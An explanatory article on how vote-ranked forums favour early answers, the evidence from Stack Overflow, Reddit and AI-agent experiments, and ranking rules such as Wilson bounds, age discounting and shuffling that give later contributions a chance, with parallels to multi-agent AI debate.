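# Ranking systems that reward slow deliberation, and what they teach about AI debate

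## What slow deliberation means for people and for language models

A ranking system is a rule for deciding which contributions to a discussion appear first or count most. Many websites rank public answers or comments by votes. Early contributions have longer to collect votes, and once one takes the lead, more readers see it. A contribution's early-arrival advantage is the extra votes or influence it gets because it came sooner, whatever its quality. Some forums, polls and forecasting sites have tried to cancel this advantage or to favour contributions that took thought, and researchers now run similar systems with groups of language models.

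In March 2021 a member of Code Golf, a site where people compete to write the shortest possible program, posted two answers to one puzzle to see how people would vote. The write-up, *An experiment into the FGITW phenomenon*, uses the forum users' abbreviation for "Fastest Gun in the West", their name for the advantage of answering early. The first answer took about ten minutes. The second went up two and a half hours later, after the member had worked on it for most of that time, and the member thought it better on almost every count. After a day the quick answer had a score of +10 and the careful one had +6, which also put it below two answers by other people. The quick answer didn't work at first, and it collected five upvotes before its author became the first to notice the mistake. After a month the scores were 12 and 9. They drew level only after two years, by which time the write-up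 may have been sending voters to the page.

That is only one puzzle, and the person who wrote both answers also judged which was better. One reader replied that they had skipped the careful answer because it looked so forbidding. But the pattern extends beyond this puzzle. *How big is the Fastest Gun in the West bias?* (2014) estimates that answering second on the programming site Stack Overflow lowers an answer's score by an average of just under half a vote.

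### Forums, deliberative polls and forecasting platforms

On a question-and-answer forum such as Stack Overflow, anyone can post an answer, readers vote it up or down, and the highest-scoring answer usually appears first. Other forums rank by recent activity, or add a more slowly changing layer to the daily discussion. *Internet Community Design* gives the example of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, whose members distilled their ongoing arguments into lists of frequently asked questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German report, puts the number of new questions on Stack Overflow at 969 in September 2026, down from 207,169 in March 2014. Many programmers now ask an AI assistant instead. The company has opened a trial exchange where AI agents share knowledge and verify solutions, according to a statement reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*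 (2026). AI agents are therefore starting to face the problem of ranking answers as well as writing them.

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue. Between the two surveys, participants get balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and put questions from those groups to competing experts and politicians, as the method's designers, Fishkin and Luskin, describe in *The Academic debate*. James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and organisers have used it more than 150 times, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. It has no upvotes or ranked list, and is a ranking system only in the sense that the answers people give after the discussion are the ones that count, while their first answers are used for comparison.

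Forecasting platforms ask for probabilities. Metaculus, one of the best known, poses questions that events will settle, such as whether the price of Brent crude will pass $140 a barrel before a given date. It combines the answers into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, whereas vote-ranked forums favor earlier contributions. Once the outcome is known, Metaculus scores each forecaster. Its *Scores FAQ* defines a scoring rule as a function that takes a prediction and an outcome and returns a number, so forecasters can't raise their scores by sounding convincing. AI systems also compete on the platform. In the summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

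### Four meanings of "slow"

The careful Code Golf answer was slow in several ways. It took more hours to appear and more effort to write, and it arrived after other answers already had votes. How well it did also depended on when someone judged it, since it was well behind after a day and level after two years.

People's more thoughtful answers usually come later, because effort takes hours and an answer loses places in the queue while it is being written. But an answer can be late without being more thoughtful. The same author often writes quick answers for fun, then delays posting them so that they don't stick at the top of the page and distort the voting.

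For a language model, waiting is completely separate from deliberating. A model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of one, and it computes only while processing them. If an operator waits a day before submitting a question, the model works from the same text with the same internal settings as it would have the day before. Waiting adds nothing unless something outside the model changes, as when a forecasting bot with web access finds news published during the delay.

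Extra tokens do help, even when they mean nothing. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tests models with filler (rows of dots, letters or numbers) between a question and its answer. In one test, the researchers told the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and to write its own filler, which it did in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted instead. Filler placed before the question did not improve accuracy, probably because the model can use only earlier text when it processes each token, so it can't work on the question while processing dots that come before it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) traces the idea to the "pause" tokens that Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2024 to give a model "thinking time", a phrase that is accurate only if "time" means processing.

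Most AI effort consists of written reasoning, web searches and calls to other programs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes forecasting systems built on ordinary chatbots as slower and more expensive to use because they do more work. The delay is a by-product of that work, so a rule that favoured AI contributions for arriving late would reward something anyone could produce with a timer, without doing the work.

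Speaking order matters to models for a different reason. A model that speaks later has the earlier speeches in its input, and it may correct them or just agree with them. Whoever decides at the end also reads the speeches in some order, and can be swayed by position bias, the tendency to favour an item because of where it appears in a list or transcript. Speaking later can be a disadvantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that a strong model has less influence over the group's answer when it speaks last, and in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) judges were right more often when the truthful side spoke first.

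Finally, the same contribution can score differently depending on when it is judged. Forecasts are often measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. In a discussion of 2023 figures under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, one commenter pointed out that the platform's community forecast scored 0.092 when judged at the moment questions resolved and 0.126 when judged over their whole lifetime. The first score is better because forecasts are easier to get right near the deadline, not because the forecasters had become more skilled. This applies to bots as much as to people.

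### Three settings with language models

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) formalizes this with $N$ agents and $T$ rounds. In round 1, each agent $i$ answers the question $x$ alone, producing $y_{i,1}$. In each later round $t$, it reads all the answers from round $t-1$, including its own, and produces a new answer $y_{i,t}$. The most frequent answer after round $T$ wins. Suppose three copies of a model solve a shopping problem. Two answer $42, and the third answers $38 because it included a discount the others missed. In round 2, the two may correct their answers, or the third may switch to the majority's. A final vote is the most common way to end a debate, used in 46.4% of the designs that the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) classifies.

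In judged debate, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, and a separate judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) uses both on disputed claims about Covid-19 and the climate, with the small model Qwen-2.5-7B as the judge in some runs.

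In the remaining setting, people deliberate and AI assists. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a deliberative poll from November 2025 in which 503 people in the United States and India used an AI-assisted online platform to discuss what AI agents should be free to do. Deliberation can also involve just one person questioning one model. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe a conference organiser checking whether a model's schedule has no clashes. The organiser picks one of the schedule's $J$ requirements at random and checks it against fixed records, then picks another, and rejects the schedule at the first failure.

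Their analysis shows that more rounds catch more bad schedules but also reject more good ones. A schedule with a clash fails each random check with probability at least $1/J$, so it survives $k$ correctly executed checks with probability at most $(1-1/J)^k$. A sound schedule can also fail if the model gives an inadequate reply to a fair question. With $J = 10$ requirements, a model that replies adequately 99% of the time and an organiser who never tires, 20 checks pass a bad schedule at most 12% of the time and a good one about 82% of the time. Doubling the checks cuts the first figure to 1.5%, but it also cuts the second to about 67%.

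### What the studies measure

An answer is accurate if it matches one that someone can establish independently of the discussion, such as the solution to a maths problem or an event that has since happened. Studies of deliberation often measure something other than accuracy.

One alternative is to measure knowledge, usually by scoring people on factual questions about the topic. But people who have learned how a pension scheme works can still be wrong about what a reform would do to it, so a higher score doesn't show that their conclusions are more accurate.

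Opinion change is the standard result of a deliberative poll. At a London event in January 2010, the share of participants who wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union fell from 60% to 45%, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Neither figure can be checked against an answer key. The Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 participants across the United States with 273 controls in October 2025. Such a comparison can separate the effect of the event from the effect of that month's news, but it cannot show that opinions moved in the right direction. Measuring attitude change in language models has the same limit. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) scores the attitudes of a neutral, a Republican and a Democrat agent. It finds that the opening speaker pulled everyone's early attitudes towards its own side,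 but that this effect had mostly gone by the closing remarks. The agents' final attitudes were much the same whoever began, but they could still have been wrong.

Then there is rated quality: votes, experts' marks, participants' satisfaction. The broken Code Golf program had five upvotes.

Accuracy is the only outcome measured by comparing the conclusion with the facts, so it is the only direct evidence of whether a mechanism brings answers closer to the truth. But it can't be measured on many of the questions people deliberate about, because they are partly matters of values and have no answer key. A deliberative poll on such a question may still be worth holding for other reasons, but its results can't be used as evidence that discussion finds the truth.

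### What discussion has to beat

Even a rise in accuracy does not show that discussion helped, because asking several people or models improves accuracy before they discuss anything. The independent vote is the majority answer among respondents who have not seen each other's answers. If each respondent gets a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. Metaculus explains the success of its community prediction the same way, saying that separate biases tend to balance out unless the whole group shares one. This exception is important for copies of one model, which may all make the same mistake.

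Self-consistency means sampling several chains of reasoning from a single model and taking the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A debate may therefore outperform one model answering once only because it produces more answers.

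An equal-budget comparison is meant to rule that out by giving the debate and its alternative the same amount of computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three agents debating for three rounds, which produces nine answers, with a vote among nine independent samples. In that comparison, debate's advantage over a single agent disappears. *MADIAVE* (2025) compares two agents debating for five rounds with ten separate calls to one model, and debate stays slightly ahead at inferring product attributes.

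Two methods that make the same number of model calls can still use different amounts of computation. Suppose a question takes 100 tokens and an answer 300. Nine independent samples then process 3,600 tokens. A debate with three agents and three rounds also makes nine calls, but it processes 9,000 tokens because every agent in rounds 2 and 3 must also read three earlier answers. Reading a token takes less computation than writing one, so the debate uses less than 2.5 times as much computation. Even so, a debate that wins narrowly with the same number of calls may have won because of the extra reading.

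Studies of people could apply the same standard but are seldom held to it. Control groups that only fill in questionnaires don't spend a weekend on the issue as the deliberators do. In an equal-budget study, members of the control group would get the same briefing papers and the same number of hours to work alone, and then vote.

Discussion can beat a vote only if it gives participants information they did not already have. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), existing debate methods did no better than the vote when every agent could see all the evidence, but organised groups of agents beat the vote when the evidence was spread over more documents than one agent could read. Strangers on a forum or in a random sample of citizens bring different jobs, memories and sources, while three copies of one model given the same question start with the same information unless someone gives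 them different sources.

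## How voting on forums favours the first to post

The first answer to a question is the only one on the page for a while. Everyone who opens the question in that time sees it, and some of them vote for it. On a forum that sorts answers by score, those votes put it above the next answer to arrive. Many readers stop before they reach the bottom of the page, so the top answer keeps getting more views than the one below it, and so more votes.

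Herding, the tendency of voters to follow earlier voters, can add to an early answer's lead. Forums usually show the score next to each answer, and a high score may win votes even from people who have read all the answers.

When an answer's rank affects how many people read it, a better answer posted late may never catch up with earlier ones. If the late start were its only disadvantage, it would catch up given enough readers.

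### A better answer that still loses

Suppose 20% of the people who read answer A vote for it, while 30% of those who read answer B vote for B. A is posted first, and 50 people read it before B appears, so A has 10 votes when B starts from zero. After that, every visitor reads the top answer, but only some read the second.

| Visitors who also read the second answer | A's votes per 100 visitors | B's votes per 100 visitors | Visitors B needs to draw level |
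|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| 80% | 20 | 24 | 250 |
| 50% | 20 | 15 | never |

In the last row, readers still prefer B, but A's lead grows by five votes with every 100 visitors.

In general, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances that a reader votes for each answer, $r$ the share of visitors who read the second answer, and $h$ the number who came before B was there. B gains on A only if $r\,p_B > p_A$, which here means that more than two-thirds of visitors must read on. If they do, B draws level after

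$$\frac{h\,p_A}{r\,p_B - p_A}$$

further visitors. B can still lose if the question runs out of readers first. With 80% reading on and only 200 more visitors, A finishes two votes ahead. If B does get past A, the two swap places and the loop starts working for B, whose lead then grows by 14 votes per 100 visitors.

These are averages, and with so few votes, chance could reverse the order. The example also leaves out herding, which would raise A's 20% as its score rose.

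### Random votes on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested whether votes cause more votes on Reddit, a site where members vote on each other's posts and comments. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program picked the newest post every two minutes and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The program cast any vote after a random delay of 0 to 60 minutes and checked the post's score four days later. A second program did the same with comments. The results cover 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

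Not counting the program's own vote, upvoted posts had final scores 11% higher on average than untouched ones, and downvoted posts 5% lower. An upvote did not significantly change a comment's average score, but a downvote cut it by 37%. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so one downvote may have been enough to hide a new comment. Muchnik and colleagues had earlier found the reverse on a smaller news site, where an upvote raised comments' scores and a downvote had little effect. That site sorted comments by date, so the extra upvote could not have moved a comment up the page, and herding is the likelier explanation.

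Glenski and Weninger expected an immediate vote to matter more than a late one. Delay made little difference for posts, where a vote cast after an hour still had an effect. Votes on comments had less effect the later they were cast, and an upvote after an hour had no detectable effect.

Chance decided which posts got the extra vote, so the quality of the posts can't explain the difference, and the result is causal evidence that one early vote leads to more. The experiment randomised votes, not posting times, so it doesn't measure the whole advantage of posting early. The averages are also a poor guide to an ordinary post, because at least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less and the extra vote mattered most among high-scoring posts.

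The evidence that rank brings attention is weaker. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded r/popular, Reddit's list of trending posts, every two minutes for 11 months and followed 10,000 posts. Posts lower on the list gained comments more slowly, and the rate fell sharply below rank 80. A post with twice as many votes in the past ten minutes as an otherwise similar one had 161% higher odds of staying in the top 50. Both findings are correlations, and an interesting post attracts comments whatever its rank. The list also drops posts as they age, after an average of about six hours in the top 100, whereas a Stack Overflow answer can keep its place for years.

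### Comparing earlier and later answers

The estimate of just under half a vote (0.47) in *How big is the Fastest Gun in the West bias?* comes from questions with exactly two answers, neither with a negative score. When the answers arrived between one and five minutes apart, the gap was 0.43, so a longer head start made little difference. On questions with a thousand views or fewer, the gap was 0.35. The loop would make the gap smaller there, but questions with few views also get fewer votes of any kind, which would shrink the gap too. The write-up argues that a better answer can overcome a handicap of this size on most questions.

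*Knowledge fixation and accretion* (2014) looks instead at which answer the asker accepts. In a random sample of 1,000 Stack Overflow answers, askers accepted 65% of first answers but only 20% of fourth answers. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a first answer is sometimes the only one, and an asker can accept only one answer per question. In a separate test, arrival order predicted acceptance correctly 60% of the time and the answer's length 56%. The time since the question was posted predicted it 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, so arriving before other answers mattered more than arriving quickly. However, the paper cites a 2011 study of Yahoo Answers by Shah, in which the sixth answer to arrive was the most likely to be chosen.

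In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) used data from 250 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, to model which answer a voter would choose given the state of the page just before the vote. The two strongest predictors were an answer's position on the page and its share of all the words there. Both grew stronger as the number of answers rose from 2 to 20, which suggests that voters rely more on shortcuts when there is more to read. The order in which answers arrived had little weight of its own. This fits the loop, in which an early answer gains mostly by reaching the top.

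This is also only a correlation, and Burghardt and colleagues point out that people who vote late, when many answers are already posted, may just be lazier voters than those who vote early.

### Are early answerers more skilled?

If the best programmers are also the quickest, first answers deserve more votes. Burghardt and colleagues cite some evidence for this from earlier research on Stack Overflow, where early answers tended to come from users with higher reputations (points earned from other people's votes). *How big is the Fastest Gun in the West bias?* notes in a footnote that its figure may be too high for this reason.

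On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) studied the forum's discussions from 2013 to 2015 in *Winning Arguments*. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Earlier challengers still did better when the researchers compared only first-time participants.

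That rules out experience on the forum as the explanation but not general ability, since more able newcomers may also reply sooner. The vote loop can't be the whole explanation either, because the person who posted the opinion awards the delta and may read replies as they come in. A tenth challenger may also be repeating an argument that has already worked. Tan and colleagues make no causal claim.

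Another check is to judge comments without looking at their votes. In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), Ye, Grogan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate almost 3.2 million comments on 96,123 posts in Reddit's mental-health forums. It scored each comment out of ten on seven qualities, such as relevance, empathy and practical suggestions. Comments from the first half hour scored lower on average than those from the next half hour, but earlier comments tended to receive more upvotes.

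GPT-4 scored the top-ranked comment under a post 5.63 out of 10 on average, and the comment it scored highest averaged 7.83, which is 39% higher. No reordering could achieve a larger gain, because the same scores were used to choose the best comment and to measure the improvement. GPT-4's scores may also not match how much a reply helped someone in distress.

Ye and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the loop from the effect of being on the page longer. They simulated voters who arrive at an even rate and choose at random among the comments posted so far. Early comments still came out ahead, but by less than on Reddit. The researchers think the difference comes from the attention that higher-ranked comments attract. The assumption that voters arrive at an even rate is a weakness, though. These posts got 93% of their comments within a day, and if voters also arrive mostly in the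 first hours, random voting would favour early comments more than it does in the simulation.

Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, get closest to a causal estimate from ordinary voting records. They used an instrumental variable, something that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was how soon and in what order each answer arrived on three Stack Exchange sites, covering English, mathematics and computer use. They reason that an answer that arrives second gets fewer early votes, but that later voters have no other reason to like it less. They also adjusted for the reputation that the writer had earned from answering.

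Early votes and early position both raised later votes on all three sites. An ordinary regression, which doesn't separate an answer's quality from its luck, made the effect of early votes look about twice as large as it was and understated the effect of position, by nearly half on the English site. The method depends on reputation capturing whatever skill quick answerers have. The estimates are probably too high if reputation misses some of that skill, and probably too low if late answers are better because they took longer.

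Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, try to estimate quality itself. Using voting histories from 120 Stack Exchange communities up to October 2022, they model the chance that a vote is positive as

$$P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma\!\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $R$ the share of its existing votes that are positive, $L$ its relative length and $D$ its place on the page, counting from 1 at the top. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights $\lambda$, $\nu$ and $\beta$ measure how far existing votes, length and position sway voters, and $q$ is what remains.

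Since nobody knows the true quality of the answers, Liu and colleagues compared their ranking with helpfulness ratings from another OpenAI model, GPT-4o. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. In the politics community, ranking by votes scored 0.08 and ranking by $q$ scored 0.26, which is still loose agreement. That was the biggest improvement among the eight communities they report in detail, but $q$ agreed with GPT-4o better than votes did in 81% of all 120 communities. The records contain only the votes people cast, so the model doesn't account for people who read an answer without voting.

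Skill may well explain part of the gap on Stack Overflow, but it can't explain the effect of the random votes on Reddit or the result of the Code Golf puzzle where one person wrote both answers.

### AI agents and AI search

AI agents can give an arbitrary head start even more weight than people do. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of 114 economics papers and asked which ones they would read in full. The agents chose one after another, and each saw how many earlier agents in its community had picked each paper. In 20 communities of ten agents, Chupilkin credited randomly chosen papers with five picks before the agents started choosing. Agents picked those papers 60% of the time and papers without the head start 14% of the time. Each agent saw the list in a different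 random order, so a paper's position in the list can't explain the difference.

This effect is causal and far larger than the one on Reddit, but five picks in a group of ten are also a much stronger signal than one vote on a public site. A larger experiment with no planted picks compared communities that could see earlier choices with communities that couldn't. Both kinds of community ranked the papers in almost the same order overall. Seeing the counts mostly concentrated the agents' choices on papers they already favoured.

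*Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, the earliest quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, and the latest quarter received 1.9. The medians were 21 and 1. Neither comparison corrects for the extra days that early agents had to collect votes, and more sophisticated users may have been running the early agents, so this is weak evidence for a feedback loop that favours the first to post.

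AI search can also pass this advantage on to people who never open the thread. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions, three times each, to Reddit Answers, a feature that searches the site and writes a summary. They compared the comments it used with others from the same threads. A comment's score was the strongest predictor of selection, and earlier comments were also more likely to be selected. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of the 14.7 million collected, but only 0.53% of those selected. This is a correlation, and many high-scoring comments deserve to be selected. But if an early comment owes its score to its timing, the summary will favour it too, and will probably leave out a late correction with few votes.

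## Ranking rules that give later contributions a chance

An early comment leads partly because it has had longer to collect votes. A site can remove that advantage by ranking comments by the share of their votes that are upvotes instead of by the number of upvotes. But a plain percentage is too crude, because a comment with a single upvote would rank above one with 99 upvotes and one downvote.

### Ranking by the share of upvotes

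Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommended a more cautious percentage, using a formula that Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927. If $n$ people have voted and a share $\hat p$ of them voted up, the comment's score is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The formula treats a comment's votes so far as a sample of the votes it would get if everyone voted. It gives the lower end of a range that probably contains the true share of upvotes. The range is wide when there are few votes. A larger $z$ makes the estimate more cautious, and 1.96 is the usual choice for a 95% range.

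| Comment | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.59 |
| Late | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.72 |
| Brand new | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 |

The late comment ranks above the early one even though its net score is 40 points lower. Six upvotes out of six, which give a bound of 0.61, would have been enough to put it there.

Reddit adopted this rule for comments in 2009 and called it "best". The forum LessWrong followed, announcing in *New best comment sorting system* that good late comments should become much easier to see. In a passage reprinted in Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), the cartoonist Randall Munroe argued that the rule's mistakes wouldn't last, because a comment ranked too high gets more readers, whose votes soon bring it down. But a comment ranked too low may never get the votes needed to move it up.

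Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that early comments still held the top places on Reddit, and that a comment needs about 25 votes before its score settles. That estimate is optimistic, because a comment that 85% of voters like still has a lower bound of only about 0.66 after 25 votes, with $z = 1.96$. Miller's code gives a comment with no votes a score of 0, the same as a comment with ten downvotes and no upvotes.

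The rule would change rankings less on Stack Overflow. Voters there lose reputation when they vote an answer down, so downvotes are rarer. This was one of the company's reasons in 2009 for doubting that the rule suited its site. If an answer has $n$ upvotes and no downvotes, the bound is $n/(n+z^2)$, which rises with every upvote. If nobody votes down, the answers therefore stay in order of votes, and the first answer keeps the full advantage of having been posted earlier.

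Miller also suggests counting upvotes per page view, since a reader who doesn't vote also gives some information. This does more to cancel a head start. In the previous section's example, 20% of readers voted for answer A and 30% for the later answer B, but B never caught up when only half of visitors read as far as B. If Wilson's formula uses the number of readers instead of voters, B is ahead by the fortieth visitor after it appears, with a score of 0.15 (six votes from 20 readers) against A's 0.13 (18 votes from 90).

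The difficulty is knowing who has read what. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* proposes estimating this from each reader's screen size and how far down they scrolled. It would be easier with AI agents, because the operator can record exactly which text each agent received.

### Showing comments that have no votes yet

Wilson's lower bound protects readers from overrated comments but gives new ones low scores. EFAVDB's *Ranking revisited* suggests starting every item with a few hidden upvotes and downvotes. With three of each, a new comment scores 0.50, and a comment with ten real downvotes scores 0.19. The late comment in the table still scores higher than the early one, 0.81 to 0.66.

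A new comment would still start below anything that most readers have approved. Single Lunch suggests sometimes placing new comments near the top on purpose, using a method called Thompson sampling. For each comment, the site uses the votes so far to work out how likely each possible share of upvotes is, draws a share at random according to those probabilities, and sorts the page by the draws. For the comment with 100 upvotes out of 150 votes, the draw is almost always close to 0.66. If every share is equally likely at the start, the draw for a comment with no votes can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so that comment lands above the established one about a third of the time. After one upvote, it does so about 56% of the time. As a comment gets more votes, its draws vary less, and a bad comment stops appearing near the top.

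Readers see more bad comments as a result. If a page has 20 comments with no votes, about seven of them will rank above the established one at any moment. *Randomize HN* (2013) proposed a simpler version for Hacker News, a technology forum, which would show a random selection of new posts on the front page. According to a 2019 note, the forum had since attracted many more poor submissions, so each good one would get less of the random exposure.

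### Discounting votes by age

The developers of Lemmy, software for running forums like Reddit, rejected Wilson's formula because it ignores time. The usual alternative is to divide a post's score by its age, or by some power of its age. A post with 40 votes after eight hours has five votes per hour, so it ranks below one with 12 votes after two hours, which has six.

Reddit's "hot" list uses logarithms to similar effect. According to mitodl's *Sorting*, a developers' guide, a post needs ten times as many net votes for every 12.5 hours of age to stay level with newer ones, so a post with 100 net votes ties with one that is 12.5 hours newer and has 10. A quick start still helps, because going from one vote to ten raises a post as much as going from ten to 100.

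Discounting by age suits a news page, where readers want something new. It doesn't reward the time spent writing a post, and it hurts posts that take a long time to read, because the discount grows while readers make up their minds. On a question-and-answer page, it would eventually push a correct old answer below a worse new one. Stack Overflow's optional "Trending" order, introduced in 2022, avoids part of this problem by discounting old votes instead of old answers. An old answer can keep its place as long as people keep voting for it.

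At the extreme, a site ignores votes and lists the newest comments first. Berry and Taylor (2017), in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, compared that order with ranking by social feedback, such as likes, in a field experiment on large public Facebook pages in the summer of 2016. For a small random selection of the posts each person viewed, the experiment randomly assigned one of the two orders. It covered 45.4 million viewer-post pairs.

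To measure quality, 23 raters scored a sample of comments from 1 (such as spam or abuse) to 5 (exceptional). Berry and Taylor then trained a program to predict from a comment's text whether it would score at least 3, the level at which it contributes to a conversation. The average prediction for the top comments people saw was 0.20 with newest-first ranking and 0.45 with feedback ranking.

People who saw the feedback ranking wrote about as many comments as the others, but theirs were 50% more likely to count as high quality. Frequent commenters improved whether their records were poor or good, so the difference didn't come only from better writers joining in.

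This is causal evidence that ranking by votes or likes shows people better-written comments than listing the newest first. Part of the gap may be specific to Facebook, where people often post just a friend's name to alert them to something. The measure also doesn't assess whether comments are true. On posts with more than 1,000 comments, the quality of what people saw under feedback ranking stopped rising. Berry and Taylor suggest that a few comments may have collected so many likes that good new ones could no longer overtake them. The experiment didn't test a rule that adjusts votes for earlier comments' head start, and such a rule might have done better than either ranking.

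### Random order and hidden scores

Stack Exchange used to list answers with equal scores from oldest to newest. In August 2009 it began putting them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) compared votes on Stack Overflow before and after the change. Voters were up to 30% more likely to choose the older of two tied answers when it always came first than when the order was random. The effect was largest on crowded pages. With 15 answers, the older one won the vote about 45% of the time when it came first and about 35% when the order was random.

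The site was growing fast, so voters before and after the change may have differed in other ways. But Burghardt and colleagues also ran an experiment in which paid online workers picked the best of two or eight real answers to questions about English. Some workers saw the answers in random order without scores. Others saw invented scores, with the answers sorted by them. When there were eight answers with invented scores, 68% of choices came from the top half of the page, although the answers' positions were random.

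Averaging over all the positions in which an answer appeared gave a steadier measure of what workers liked. The same answers tended to be popular whether workers saw two answers or eight. Burghardt and colleagues therefore recommend that a site shuffle the answers and hide their scores at first, then rank them by the votes collected in that period. This is fair to a late answer only if that answer also gets a period of shuffling.

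Hiding scores probably helps later contributions less than shuffling the order does. In the experiments for *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014), workers recommended stories with or without seeing each story's existing votes. According to Dev and colleagues' summary, visible votes affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position and content did.

Reddit offers only this weaker remedy as an ordinary setting. Since 2013, moderators have been able to hide the scores of new comments for up to a day, though the site still sorts the comments by votes. Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, compared 34 software and data-science communities that hid scores with 34 similar ones that didn't. With hidden scores, 80% of posts got at least one reply, against 71% with visible scores. But posts with replies also got more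 poor replies (0.16 per post, against 0.10) and fewer blocks of code (0.14 against 0.24), which take more effort to write. People may put in less work when they can't show off their scores.

Tausczik and Cupani expected hidden scores to draw attention away from the first comments and lead to fuller discussions, but they found little or no sign of that. Their test was weak because half of the communities that hid scores did so for an hour or less, and the researchers couldn't see when people voted. Moderators also chose the setting themselves, so the differences may reflect how they ran their communities. Some forecasting platforms hide the crowd's forecast at first for much the same reason.

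In 2021 Stack Overflow also stopped pinning the answer the asker accepted to the top of the page. Askers often accept the first answer, so pinning it could keep an early answer there permanently.

### Judging again after a delay

A forum can keep its daily ranking and judge contributions again later, but waiting achieves little if the early votes still count. On r/AmItheAsshole, where Reddit users judge who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, a program tallies the comments after 18 hours. Between November 2022 and April 2023, according to *amitheasshole flairs*, the top comment appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post.

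Every winter, LessWrong members hold a review in which they nominate, discuss and vote again on posts from the previous calendar year. A post from January of that year has had 11 more months to collect ordinary votes than a post from December, but both start the review with zero votes. A post that few people read the first time can still lose, because someone has to remember and nominate it.

The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, held a similar vote called the Decade Review, in which members could score each post from −9 to +9. *Karma Police* compares the first 150 posts in that review with the forum's ranking by karma (its ordinary votes), adjusted because older posts had fewer potential voters. The correlation was 0.47, and more than half of the review's posts were missing from the top 371 by karma. The correlation is rough because the comparison gave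 every missing post a rank of 1,000.

The later judgements weren't necessarily more accurate, because members had a lot to read and probably missed some good posts. *Karma Police* also proposes letting people bet on the result of the next review and ranking posts by those forecasts straight away. This would give readers some of the benefit of hindsight before the review, provided the forecasters can tell which posts will last.

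*Internet Community Design* proposes several rounds of selection, each slower than the one before. A member highlights a useful stretch of chat and turns it into a comment, which people discuss for hours or days. The best comments on a topic go into a wiki page, where others add links and corrections. Good pages move on to larger forums, and a few reach the feed that every Reddit user sees. Each stage brings new readers, who can judge the material regardless of who spoke first in the original chat.

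The first stage is the weak point, because people can't promote a remark they never noticed. The proposal treats such losses as acceptable and cites 4chan, an anonymous forum whose discussions usually disappear within days. Users there keep copies of what they like and repost variations until one catches on. The proposal also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that anyone explaining the same thing for the third time should write it up. It reports no trial of the full design.

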